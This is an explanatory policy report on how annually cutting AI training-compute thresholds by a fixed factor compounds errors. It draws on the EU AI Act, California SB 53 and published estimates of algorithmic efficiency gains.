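# Compounding error in repeated multiplicative cuts to AI compute thresholds

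## Why a compute threshold might be cut every year

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to an AI model. The United States introduced the first one in 2023, in an executive order that President Trump later revoked, and the European Union and California both have one in force today. Developers keep finding ways to achieve the same capabilities with less computation, so a fixed threshold that once covered the models legislators worried about will, a few years later, miss models that are just as capable.

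One remedy is to cut the threshold by a fixed factor every year. That factor is a guess about the future, and any error in it compounds with each cut. Suppose the schedule assumes that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, when it actually falls by a factor of two. After five years, the threshold would be about 7.6 times lower than it should be.

### Training compute and what a threshold triggers

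A developer trains a model by running large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes over the whole run. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. This total is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which engineers measure in operations per second. A law journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, likens the total to the distance a car has traveled, which would make the chip's speed the car's speed.

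*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 A100s a week, and 10^26 FLOP would take ten times as many. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

Regulators chose training compute largely because it is practical. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and so, roughly, riskier. A developer can estimate the amount before training begins, and outsiders such as the company renting out the chips can check it. But compute is still a crude proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler want thresholds to serve as a first filter that decides which models deserve a closer look, with precautions based mostly on tests of the models themselves.

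The consequences of exceeding a compute threshold vary a good deal. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can challenge the presumption by arguing that the model, given its actual capabilities, poses no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

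California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer above the threshold must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and may not retaliate against whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The heaviest duties apply to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, the National Law Review reports. New York and Illinois have since followed with similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026).

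A threshold can also set the level above which training is banned. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, get prior approval from inspectors and accept continuing monitoring. The ban would start well below the compute used at the present frontier. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

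Both enacted figures still stand. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text of *Article 51* keeps 10^25 and shows no amendment. EU enforcement did change. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

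In November, the Governor of California recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing and emergency shutdown powers (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). None of the main proposals would change the compute threshold.

### The same capability from less compute

Suppose a model takes slightly more than 10^26 FLOP to train and can just pass a demanding test, such as finding a certain class of software flaw without help. A year later, another team with cleaner data and a better training method builds a model that passes the same test after about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The year after that, a third team needs about 2.5 × 10^25. The three models are equally capable, and if that capability is dangerous, they are equally dangerous, but a rule that starts at 10^26 FLOP covers only the first.

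The efficiency gain is the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. This example uses a factor of two, but published estimates differ. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI starts from a factor of about three and suspects that the recent trend is faster.

Here, the compute "needed" for that capability means the least with which anyone could reach it using the methods of the day. Many developers will use more. A badly run project might use 10^26 FLOP in the third year and still fail the test, but this doesn't affect where the threshold should be set, because a better team can pass with a quarter of that compute. If C(t) is the least compute that achieves the capability in year t, the true efficiency gain for that year is G = C(t)/C(t+1).

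This differs from the rate at which the best models improve. Those models improve both because developers find better methods and because they pay for larger training runs. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If methods improve by a factor of two over the same year, the new leading model is roughly as good as one trained with last year's methods on eight times last year's compute.

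Someone who mistook that eight for the efficiency gain and divided by it would set the threshold four times too low in the first year alone. The fourfold part of the improvement calls for no cut, because it comes from larger runs, which are further above the threshold. The opposite mistake is also possible. If the best models didn't improve for a year but the compute needed to match them halved, a regulator watching only the best models would see no reason to lower the threshold.

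### Two aims that call for opposite adjustments

Whether efficiency gains are a reason to lower a threshold depends on what the threshold is for. If legislators want it to cover any model able to do a certain dangerous thing, they have to lower it as methods improve, because developers can reach that capability with less compute. If they instead want it to cover only the few largest projects at any given time, on the theory that new dangers appear there first and that the companies involved can afford to comply, they have to raise it as training runs grow.

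The two aims soon require very different thresholds. Suppose the threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP, the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, and efficiency doubles every year. After three years, a regulator who wants to keep the threshold in the same relation to the largest runs should have raised it to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP. One who wants it to represent the same capability should have lowered it to 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the other figure.

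European practice leans toward following the frontier, but the legal text is less clear. The European Commission says in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that it may update the 10^25 threshold so that it continues to single out the most advanced models. Article 51(3), which gives the Commission this power, likewise ends by requiring that the thresholds "reflect the state of the art". But the grounds it lists for a change are "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold if it is meant to track a fixed level of capability. Cheaper hardware can be a reason to raise it, because it lets more and smaller firms cross a fixed threshold. The Commission could probably defend a change in either direction under this wording.

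MIRI's draft treaty has the clearer example of a compute threshold used as a proxy for capability. The treaty aims to stop anyone from training a superintelligence. MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but it uses FLOP because nobody can know what a model can do until after training, when it may be too late. There is no reason to raise a threshold with that purpose merely because companies are building larger data centers.

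Heim and Koessler also give reasons for raising a threshold that are unrelated to following the frontier, such as evidence that the models it covers are fairly harmless. Those reasons affect how bad a mistaken cut would be. An annual cut makes sense only as a way to hold a capability level fixed, and the rest of this report is about that aim.

### The schedule and existing practice

In words, the schedule is this: take the threshold on the day the rule begins, and divide it by the same number every year. In symbols,

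T(t) = T(0)/g^t

where T(0) is the original threshold, t is the number of years since then, T(t) is the threshold in force after t years, and g is the assumed factor. With T(0) = 10^25 and g = 3, the threshold falls to about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year, 1.1 × 10^24 after two and 3.7 × 10^23 after three.

If the true efficiency gain is the same number G every year, the correct threshold after t years, meaning the one that still represents the original capability, is T(0)/G^t. The schedule gives this threshold when g equals G. The schedule's formula does not use any information learned after the first day.

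Repeated cuts bring the threshold in this example below 10^22 FLOP in the seventh year. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, could perform that much training in about a week. MIRI chose 10^22 as the bottom of its monitored range partly so that hobbyists and ordinary computer users would not accidentally exceed it.

No enacted law appears to schedule annual cuts to a compute threshold. Existing rules and drafts leave adjustments to someone's judgment. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary", but doesn't specify an amount, direction or date.

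By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the state's definition of a frontier model, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The department cannot change the definition itself. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

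Under MIRI's draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. Each council member would have a veto, and the first members would be the United States and China.

MIRI wants the figures to be adjustable for several reasons. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system requires. The treaty would take perhaps one or two years to come into effect, and methods would keep improving in the meantime. Some illicit research might continue even afterward, and the technical body could notice it through the monitored runs. The draft schedules no cuts. It arguably needs them less than an ordinary law does, because it would also restrict research into better training methods. If those restrictions worked, G would fall toward one, leaving little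 for cuts to offset.

Researchers writing about threshold updates mostly recommend regular review. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) suggests revisiting the standards every three or six months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel adjust the limit when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models. Cutting the threshold on a fixed schedule avoids the delay of waiting for such a result, but it commits the regulator to a forecast.

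The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, came closest to an automatic annual adjustment. It defined the models it covered partly by compute and partly by cost. The dollar amount was to rise automatically with inflation each year, while a state agency was to set the compute figure by regulation from 2027. A legislature can tie a dollar amount to an official inflation index, but no such index exists for the compute that a fixed capability requires, so legislators who wanted the same automatic adjustment for FLOP would have to choose a value of g themselves and write it into the law.

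## Calculating how far a wrong annual factor moves the threshold

A legislator who writes g into law will almost certainly pick a number that differs from G, because researchers don't agree on G today. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, which other researchers usually round to three, as in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). By 2026 Ho's best guess had risen to about ten, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which also discusses an experimental estimate of 2.23. So someone could defend two, three or ten as the value of g.

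### The formula

After t years the threshold in force is T(0)/g^t and the correct threshold is T(0)/G^t. Dividing the one by the other gives

(T(0)/g^t) ÷ (T(0)/G^t) = G^t/g^t = (G/g)^t

The original threshold T(0) cancels out, so the error is the same whether the rule started at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The ratio G/g is the rate error, which is the error from one annual cut. The level error, (G/g)^t, is the rate error raised to the power t, the number of cuts.

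A level error below one is an overshoot, meaning the threshold is too low because the regulator has cut it further than efficiency gains warrant. A level error above one is an undershoot, meaning the threshold is too high. Inverting fractions makes them easier to read. For example, a threshold at 0.13 of its correct level is too low by a factor of 7.6.

The formula assumes that G is the same every year. If G varies, its geometric mean over the period gives the right answer.

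### Cutting by three when the truth is two

Suppose the threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP and the regulator divides it by three every year, but the compute needed for the original capability only halves each year.

| Years since the start | Threshold in force (g = 3) | Correct threshold (G = 2) | Times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.25 |
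| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.25 × 10^24 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 7.6 |

In year five, a developer who trains a model with 10^23 FLOP is over the threshold in force, although even the best team would need three times that much compute to reach the capability the rule is meant to cover. The 16 H100 chips that Scher and colleagues used as a yardstick would take about four weeks to reach the threshold in force, 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP, and about seven months to reach the correct one.

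The year-five figure would also fall below the EU's threshold for ordinary general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 FLOP as the amount above which a model that generates language, images or video normally counts as "general-purpose". If the systemic-risk threshold were 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP, every model that met the compute test for the general-purpose category would automatically fall into the systemic-risk category too. The correct threshold would still be above 10^23 FLOP.

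These figures describe the moment just after each cut. Between cuts the threshold stays fixed while methods keep improving, so the error changes within the year. In this example, the threshold is two times too high just before the first cut and 1.5 times too low just after it. Five years later, just before the sixth cut, the threshold is 3.8 times too low, down from 7.6 times just after the fifth cut. The sixth cut then makes it 11.4 times too low. Even if a regulator guessed G exactly, the threshold would drift too high by a factor of G before each annual cut. Smaller, more frequent cuts would reduce this drift but would not reduce the compounding.

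### Cutting by two when the truth is three

If the regulator assumes an annual factor of two and the correct factor is three, the middle columns of the table swap. In year five, the threshold in force is 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 7.6 times the correct value of 4.1 × 10^22. A developer could use 10^23 FLOP to train a model with the capability that worried the legislators, without having any obligations to the regulator.

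The error is much larger if the regulator cuts by three and Ho's best guess of ten is right. Each year then multiplies the error by 3.3, and after five years the threshold is about 410 times too high. The regulator has followed the same schedule as in the table and arrived at the same threshold of 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP. That threshold could be 7.6 times too low or 410 times too high, depending on how training methods changed in the meantime, and the regulator could not tell which from the schedule alone.

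With G = 10, the correct threshold after five years would be 10^20 FLOP, which a single A100 running at full speed could perform in less than four days. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that regulation based on compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. The paper cites estimates of the annual factor ranging from 3 to 60. At 60, the correct threshold after five years would be about 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP, or 41 seconds on the same A100. It is hard to believe that anyone will train a frontier-level model that quickly, so this result suggests that a factor of 60 couldn't last for five years.

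### A straight line on a logarithmic scale

Taking the base-10 logarithm of the level error turns the repeated multiplication into addition:

log(level error) = t × log(G/g)

This is a straight line through zero whose slope is the logarithm of the rate error. With g = 3 and G = 2, the slope is −0.18, so the threshold falls a further 0.18 orders of magnitude below its correct level each year and is a factor of ten too low after 5.7 years. With g = 3 and G = 10, the slope is +0.52, and the threshold is a factor of ten too high in less than two years.

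The choice of scale affects how the error looks to anyone monitoring a schedule. On a logarithmic axis, the threshold in force and the correct threshold are straight lines that start at the same point and spread apart. On an ordinary axis they seem to converge, because both are falling toward zero. In the example from the table, the gap between them shrinks from 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP after one year to 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP after five, so the regulator's mistake seems to be correcting itself. On the logarithmic axis, the gap is five times as wide after five years as after one.

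Proportion is the right measure of the error because training runs differ so much in size. A gap of 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP is about 87% of a correct threshold of 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP but less than 0.3% of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

### Errors in the starting level

A regulator can also get the original threshold wrong. If it starts k times too high, the level error after t years is

k × (G/g)^t

On the logarithmic graph, k sets the line's starting point and the rate error sets its slope. If g equals G, the threshold stays k times too high for as long as the schedule lasts.

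Methods of counting compute can produce this kind of error. A developer can estimate training compute from hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed achieved. Alternatively, the developer can multiply the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens (the small pieces into which developers split text) and then by six, roughly the number of operations each parameter requires per token.

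Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an external study commissioned by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Across 23 models with enough published detail for both calculations, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They suggest using the geometric mean of the two figures, which in the average case is within a factor of 1.18 of each. They also cite earlier work in which the methods never differed by more than a factor of two. The Commission's own guidelines ask for estimates that are accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

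Suppose legislators chose 10^25 FLOP after looking at models whose compute outsiders had estimated from hardware, but developers report figures calculated from parameters and tokens. The threshold could be off by a factor of 1.4 from the first day. If everyone keeps using the same methods, it will still be off by a factor of 1.4 in year twenty.

An error in the annual factor becomes larger than a starting error of a factor of k after log k ÷ log(G/g) years, ignoring the sign. The table gives this number of years for a few cases.

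| Rate error | Example | Years to overtake a starting error of 1.4 | of 2 | of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 3.15 against 3 | 6.9 | 14.2 | 47 |
| 1.1 | 3.3 against 3 | 3.5 | 7.3 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 3 against 2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| 3.3 | 10 against 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Assuming an annual factor of three when the true factor is two introduces a larger error at the first cut than the average difference between counting methods. If the true factor is 2.7, as Ho and colleagues' halving time implies, rounding it up to three gives a rate error of 1.11 per cut. By the fourth cut, the accumulated rounding error exceeds the difference between counting methods, and after five cuts the threshold is too low by a factor of 1.7.

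The last column shows that the rate isn't always the bigger problem. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, mostly so that it picks out a manageable number of frontier models. Legislators trying to hold a capability level fixed could easily be unsure of the starting level by the same factor of ten, since nobody knows exactly how much compute a dangerous capability takes. If they set it wrong by that much, an annual error of 1.5 would take almost six years to move the threshold as far. For a schedule that will run for only two or three years, the starting level may deserve more effort than g.

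The two errors can also temporarily offset each other. Suppose a threshold starts 1.4 times too high and is then divided by three each year, when the correct factor is two. After one year it is only 7% below the correct level, and a regulator who checked then would probably conclude that the schedule was working. By year five it is too low by a factor of 5.4. One measurement close to the correct level therefore doesn't show that the annual factor is right. Regulators need at least two measurements, some years apart, to distinguish a wrong factor from a wrong starting point.

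### Why two and three look close together

The error in the threshold depends on the ratio between the assumed annual factor and the true one, and it compounds each year. If a regulator divides the threshold by three each year when the true factor is two, the ratio is 1.5 and the threshold is 7.6 times too low after five years. The same difference of one matters far less between larger factors. Assuming 11 when the true factor is ten makes the threshold only 1.6 times too low over the same period. The difference matters most between one and two. If a regulator halves the threshold every year when methods have stopped improving, it is 32 times too low after five years.

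Modest annual factors diverge quickly, as an example from Epoch AI shows. The language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, it would have risen a million-fold in that time, which Ho thinks seems crazy given how similar the two models are as algorithms. Over six full years, an annual factor of three gives a 729-fold gain, and a factor of two gives a 64-fold gain.

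Experimental evidence suggests that people misjudge this sort of comparison. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) asked Swiss university students outside science and technology to imagine a country with 974 cases of a disease. Cases were growing by 26% a day, and social distancing and similar measures would slow this to 9%. The students estimated, without a calculator, how many cases the measures would prevent in 30 days. Their median answer was 8,600, while the correct answer is about 986,000.

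When the researchers described the same growth to another group as doubling times of three and eight days, the median answer rose to 82,000, still 12 times too low. Schonger and Sele (2021) analyzed these answers further in *Intuition and exponential growth* and found that students underestimated the effect of changing the rate by more than their errors about each rate separately would imply. Most of the students also believed that the other participants had underestimated exponential growth, so knowing about the bias evidently didn't prevent it. Although compute thresholds differ from epidemics, a legislator choosing between g = 2 and g = 3 faces the same kind of question. Legislators can use calculators, but they may not realize that the question needs calculating.

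Researchers often report efficiency gains as halving times, which can obscure how far a wrong annual factor moves the threshold. A halving time of h months corresponds to an annual factor of 2^(12/h), so annual factors of two, three and ten correspond to halving times of 12, 7.6 and 3.6 months. The gap in months between factors of two and three is slightly bigger than the gap between three and ten. But after five years, confusing two with three puts the threshold off by a factor of 7.6, while confusing three with ten puts it off by a factor of 410.

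A halving time is the number of months per halving, but the threshold depends on the number of halvings per year, so a one-month error matters much more when the halving time is short. If a regulator assumes 13 months when the true figure is 14, the threshold will be too low by a factor of 1.3 after five years. If the regulator assumes three months instead of four, it will be too low by a factor of 32. Miles per gallon misleads car buyers in the same way. Over 10,000 miles, going from 12 to 14 miles per gallon saves more fuel than going from 28 to 40.

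Logarithmic units avoid both problems. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) measures progress in efficiency doublings per year, so a doubling every 16 months is 0.75 doublings per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives its estimate as 1.76 orders of magnitude per year, and also gives the equivalent annual factor of about 60 and halving time of two months.

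| Annual factor | Halving time in months | Halvings per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 1.6 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 1.78 |

It is safe to subtract values within either of the last two columns. Annual factors of two and three differ by 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, and factors of three and ten differ by 0.52. Multiplying the difference by the number of years gives the error in the threshold, in orders of magnitude.

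### How early or late the threshold is

The students in the disease experiment did much better with a question about time. Schonger and Sele asked them how long the measures would delay the millionth case. The correct answer was about 50 days, and the median answer was 60 days among students who saw growth rates and 50 among those who saw doubling times. A legislator may find it easier to grasp that a threshold has fallen to its current level three years too early than that it is 7.6 times too low.

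To make the conversion, find the year s in which the threshold now in force would be correct. This requires G^s = g^t, which gives

s = t × log g ÷ log G

with logarithms to any base. If s is later than t, the threshold is early by s − t years, and if s is earlier, the threshold is late by t − s. The same number comes from dividing the logarithm of the level error by the logarithm of G.

With g = 3 and G = 2, the threshold in force in year five would be correct in year 7.9, so it is about 2.9 years early. If the regulator stopped cutting, methods would take that long to catch up. With g = 2 and G = 3, the threshold in force in year five was correct in year 3.2, so it is about 1.8 years late. The threshold is off by a factor of 7.6 in both cases, but methods take longer to cover that factor when they improve twofold a year than when they improve threefold.

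This makes years a poor way to compare the size of errors across different values of G. With g = 3 and G = 10, the threshold is 410 times too high but only 2.6 years late, slightly less than the 2.9 years by which the main example is early. Both the level error and the time error are useful. If the threshold is too high, the level error is how far above the correct threshold a project could go and still escape the rule, and the time error is how long the regulator has been behind. If the threshold is too low, the level error is how far below the correct threshold a project could be and still be caught needlessly, and the time error is how long the regulator would have to wait for the threshold to become correct.

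If the regulator never raises the threshold, it can be late by at most the age of the schedule, because the original figure was correct on the first day. There is no similar limit on how early it can be, and if progress slows, it can be early by decades. With g = 3 and G = 1.2, the threshold is 25 years early after five years. If G fell to one, which is roughly what the research restrictions in MIRI's draft treaty are meant to achieve, a threshold that the regulator had cut even once would never become correct.

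## Turning an efficiency estimate into a range for the future threshold

Every calculation so far has treated G as a known number, but a regulator has only an estimate of G with an interval around it, and the interval compounds just as an error does. Suppose the true factor is between 1.8 and 5.3 a year, which is a narrow interval by the standards of this research. After five years, the highest threshold consistent with that interval is more than 200 times the lowest.

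### The main estimates

The usual starting point is the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. They collected 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023 and recorded how well each predicted text from three standard datasets. They fitted an equation in which a model's errors fall with larger size, more training data and a later release date. The release date stands in for better methods, which make a later model behave as if it had more parameters and data than it does. The halving time of 8.4 months came with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which the paper's abstract rounds to 5 and 14. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. It leaves out everything developers do to a model afterward, including the training that produces reasoning models.

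Models soon approach full marks on individual benchmarks, which makes it hard to compare models released years apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It then uses three families of Llama models, each with a shared training recipe but different model sizes, to estimate how much capability extra compute adds when methods stay the same. It attributes any further gains in the leading models to better methods. Its central estimate of this improvement is a factor of six a year. The three families separately gave five, four and twenty, and the intervals around those figures run from 1 to 50.

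Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used similar logic with a different measure of capability. They used the time horizon, which the evaluation nonprofit METR defines as the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They estimated how fast training compute would have had to grow to lengthen the horizon at the observed rate if methods had not changed. They then subtracted the actual growth in compute, which left a factor of about 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37. Their estimate of the compute growth needed without new methods relies on only two families of models, and they advise caution about applying it to others.

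Of all the methods, MIRI's comes closest to what a threshold needs, because it counts developers who reach a capability by imitating a model that already has it. For each of several scores on a composite index, MIRI fits a line through the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope is a factor of 16 a year, and the 60 mentioned earlier is a weighted average. After weighing other evidence, the author expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

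Ho's best guess of ten, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, came from reviewing this literature for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho admitted that the guess might change from day to day.

The newest figure is lower, at a factor of 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four earlier estimates to get this rate for a model of how AI might speed up its own development. The pooled figure emphasizes efficiency in inference, the compute needed to run a finished model, because the paper's question depends on it. A rule about training compute needs the rate for training efficiency, which can improve at a different pace.

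The table applies each estimate to a threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP and assumes the same factor holds for all five years. It uses the sources' unrounded rates where available.

| Source | Annual factor | Interval | Correct threshold after five years (FLOP) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 5.3 (95%) | 2.4 × 10^21 to 5.1 × 10^23 | 210 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 (across families) | 3.2 × 10^16 to 10^25 | 310 million |
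| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | 1.9 to 37 (95%) | 1.4 × 10^17 to 3.6 × 10^23 | 2.5 million |
| MIRI | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) | 3.1 × 10^13 to 3.1 × 10^23 | 10 billion |
| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) | 3.2 × 10^16 to 3.1 × 10^23 | 10 million |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 (range) | 4.1 × 10^20 to 1.2 × 10^24 | 3,000 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since an 80% interval would be wider at 95%. But three of the central figures (6, 10 and 20) fall outside the 95% interval in the top row. This can happen because the interval only describes how uncertain the rate is if the equation is right and the data are representative. When Epoch AI recalculated the same interval on updated data, the central estimate stayed at about three but the interval grew to between 1.5 and 64. Compounded over five years, that gives a 140-million-fold range instead of a 210-fold one.

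The six rows are also not independent. Ho is an author of three of them, and Tadepalli's pool includes the 2024 figure. Work by Ho, Denain and colleagues, by Whitfill and colleagues, and by MIRI relied on Epoch AI's data on training compute, so a systematic error in that data would affect all three.

A few other estimates appear in policy debates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of two to six, from a 2024 study. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about four in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a factor of three, but this measures the falling cost of running models, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between companies, so it is not independent support for the older estimate.

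### Why the intervals are so wide

Each model in one of these studies needs a release date, a capability score and a training compute figure. Developers often keep the compute secret, so the samples are small and leave out some of the models that matter most. With so few points, a single pair of models can produce an implausible slope. One capability level in MIRI's analysis gave an efficiency gain of 30,000 times a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Ho points out in a review for Epoch AI that treating that month as typical would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, every year.

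Which developers are included matters just as much. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute used to train the smallest models scoring above 15% on a benchmark fell 50-fold over the period studied, or 8,000-fold when the sample also included small developers. For a threshold meant to hold a capability level fixed, the larger sample is arguably the right one, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when it comes from a small developer. But small developers are more likely to have trained on the output of someone else's larger model.

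Whether that practice, known as distillation, counts as an efficiency gain under a given rule depends on whether the rule makes developers add the original model's training compute to their total. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it copied while using 3% of the training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the original.

Another difficulty is that compute and methods improved together. If every year brings both bigger training runs and better techniques, the data alone can't reveal how much of the progress came from each, a limitation that Epoch AI acknowledged in its summary of the 2024 paper. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried several ways of separating them:

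| Method | Annual factor |
|---|---|
| Effect of compute estimated from all models, progress measured among the most capable | 2.7 |
| The same, with progress measured among the most efficient | 3.5 |
| Effect of compute estimated within families (their main method) | 6 |
| The same, with progress measured among the most efficient | 9 |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability (median) | 10 |
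| Ordinary regression on compute and date together | 20 |

After five years, the thresholds in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 22,000, even though every row uses the same benchmark scores. The researchers consider the first two methods biased downward, because later models had better methods as well as more compute, which makes compute look more powerful than it is. They also prefer their main method to the last two, but the choices in the bottom half of the table are not unusual.

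Their main method is also sensitive to small differences, because it divides the yearly gain in capability by the effect of compute and then takes the exponential of the result. Suppose capability at a fixed amount of compute rises by 0.3 units a year. In the Llama 2 family, the effect of compute was 0.20, which implies an annual factor of e^(0.3/0.20), or 4.5. In the Llama 3.1 family, it was 0.12, which implies a factor of 12. The researchers could not explain why that family was different and kept it because they had no strong reason to leave it out.

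The 2024 paper avoids some of these problems but has others. Its equation assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result greatly in either direction, and Ho concedes that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Leaving out everything after pre-training probably lowers the estimate, while developers raise it by tuning their models to do well on benchmarks. All the estimates in the main table also reduce years of uneven progress to one factor, which assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the gain is the same every year and at every scale of training.

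### What the intervals imply after five years

The rest of this section uses the 2024 interval because it is the narrowest in the table and the arithmetic is easy to follow. The wider intervals also rule out anything this one rules out about long schedules.

Over five years, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 19.5 if it halves every 14 months (about 4.3 halvings) and by a factor of 4,096 if it halves every 5 months (12 halvings). If the threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP, the correct value after five years is therefore between 2.4 × 10^21 and 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP. A cluster of 16 H100 chips would take less than two days to do the lower amount of training and about a year to do the higher amount.

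A regulator who divides by three each year arrives at 4.1 × 10^22, which is well inside the range but could still be 17 times too high or 12 times too low. Rounding the interval also matters. With the original figures of 4.5 and 14.3 months, the range is 560-fold instead of 210-fold, and nearly all the difference comes from rounding 4.5 months up to 5.

Compounded over five years, Ho's 2026 interval of 2 to 50 gives thresholds from 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP down to 3.2 × 10^16, a range of 25^5, or about ten million. One A100 could perform the lower figure in under two minutes. A legislature that adopted a five-year schedule on this evidence would commit itself to a number that an experienced researcher could not estimate to within seven orders of magnitude. Choosing a better g would move the threshold to a more sensible place in the range but would not narrow the range.

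A shorter horizon narrows the range. The 2026 interval gives a 25-fold range after one year, about the same as the 2024 interval gives after three. A regulator who could tolerate a tenfold range could look ahead a little over two years with the 2024 interval and less than nine months with the 2026 interval.

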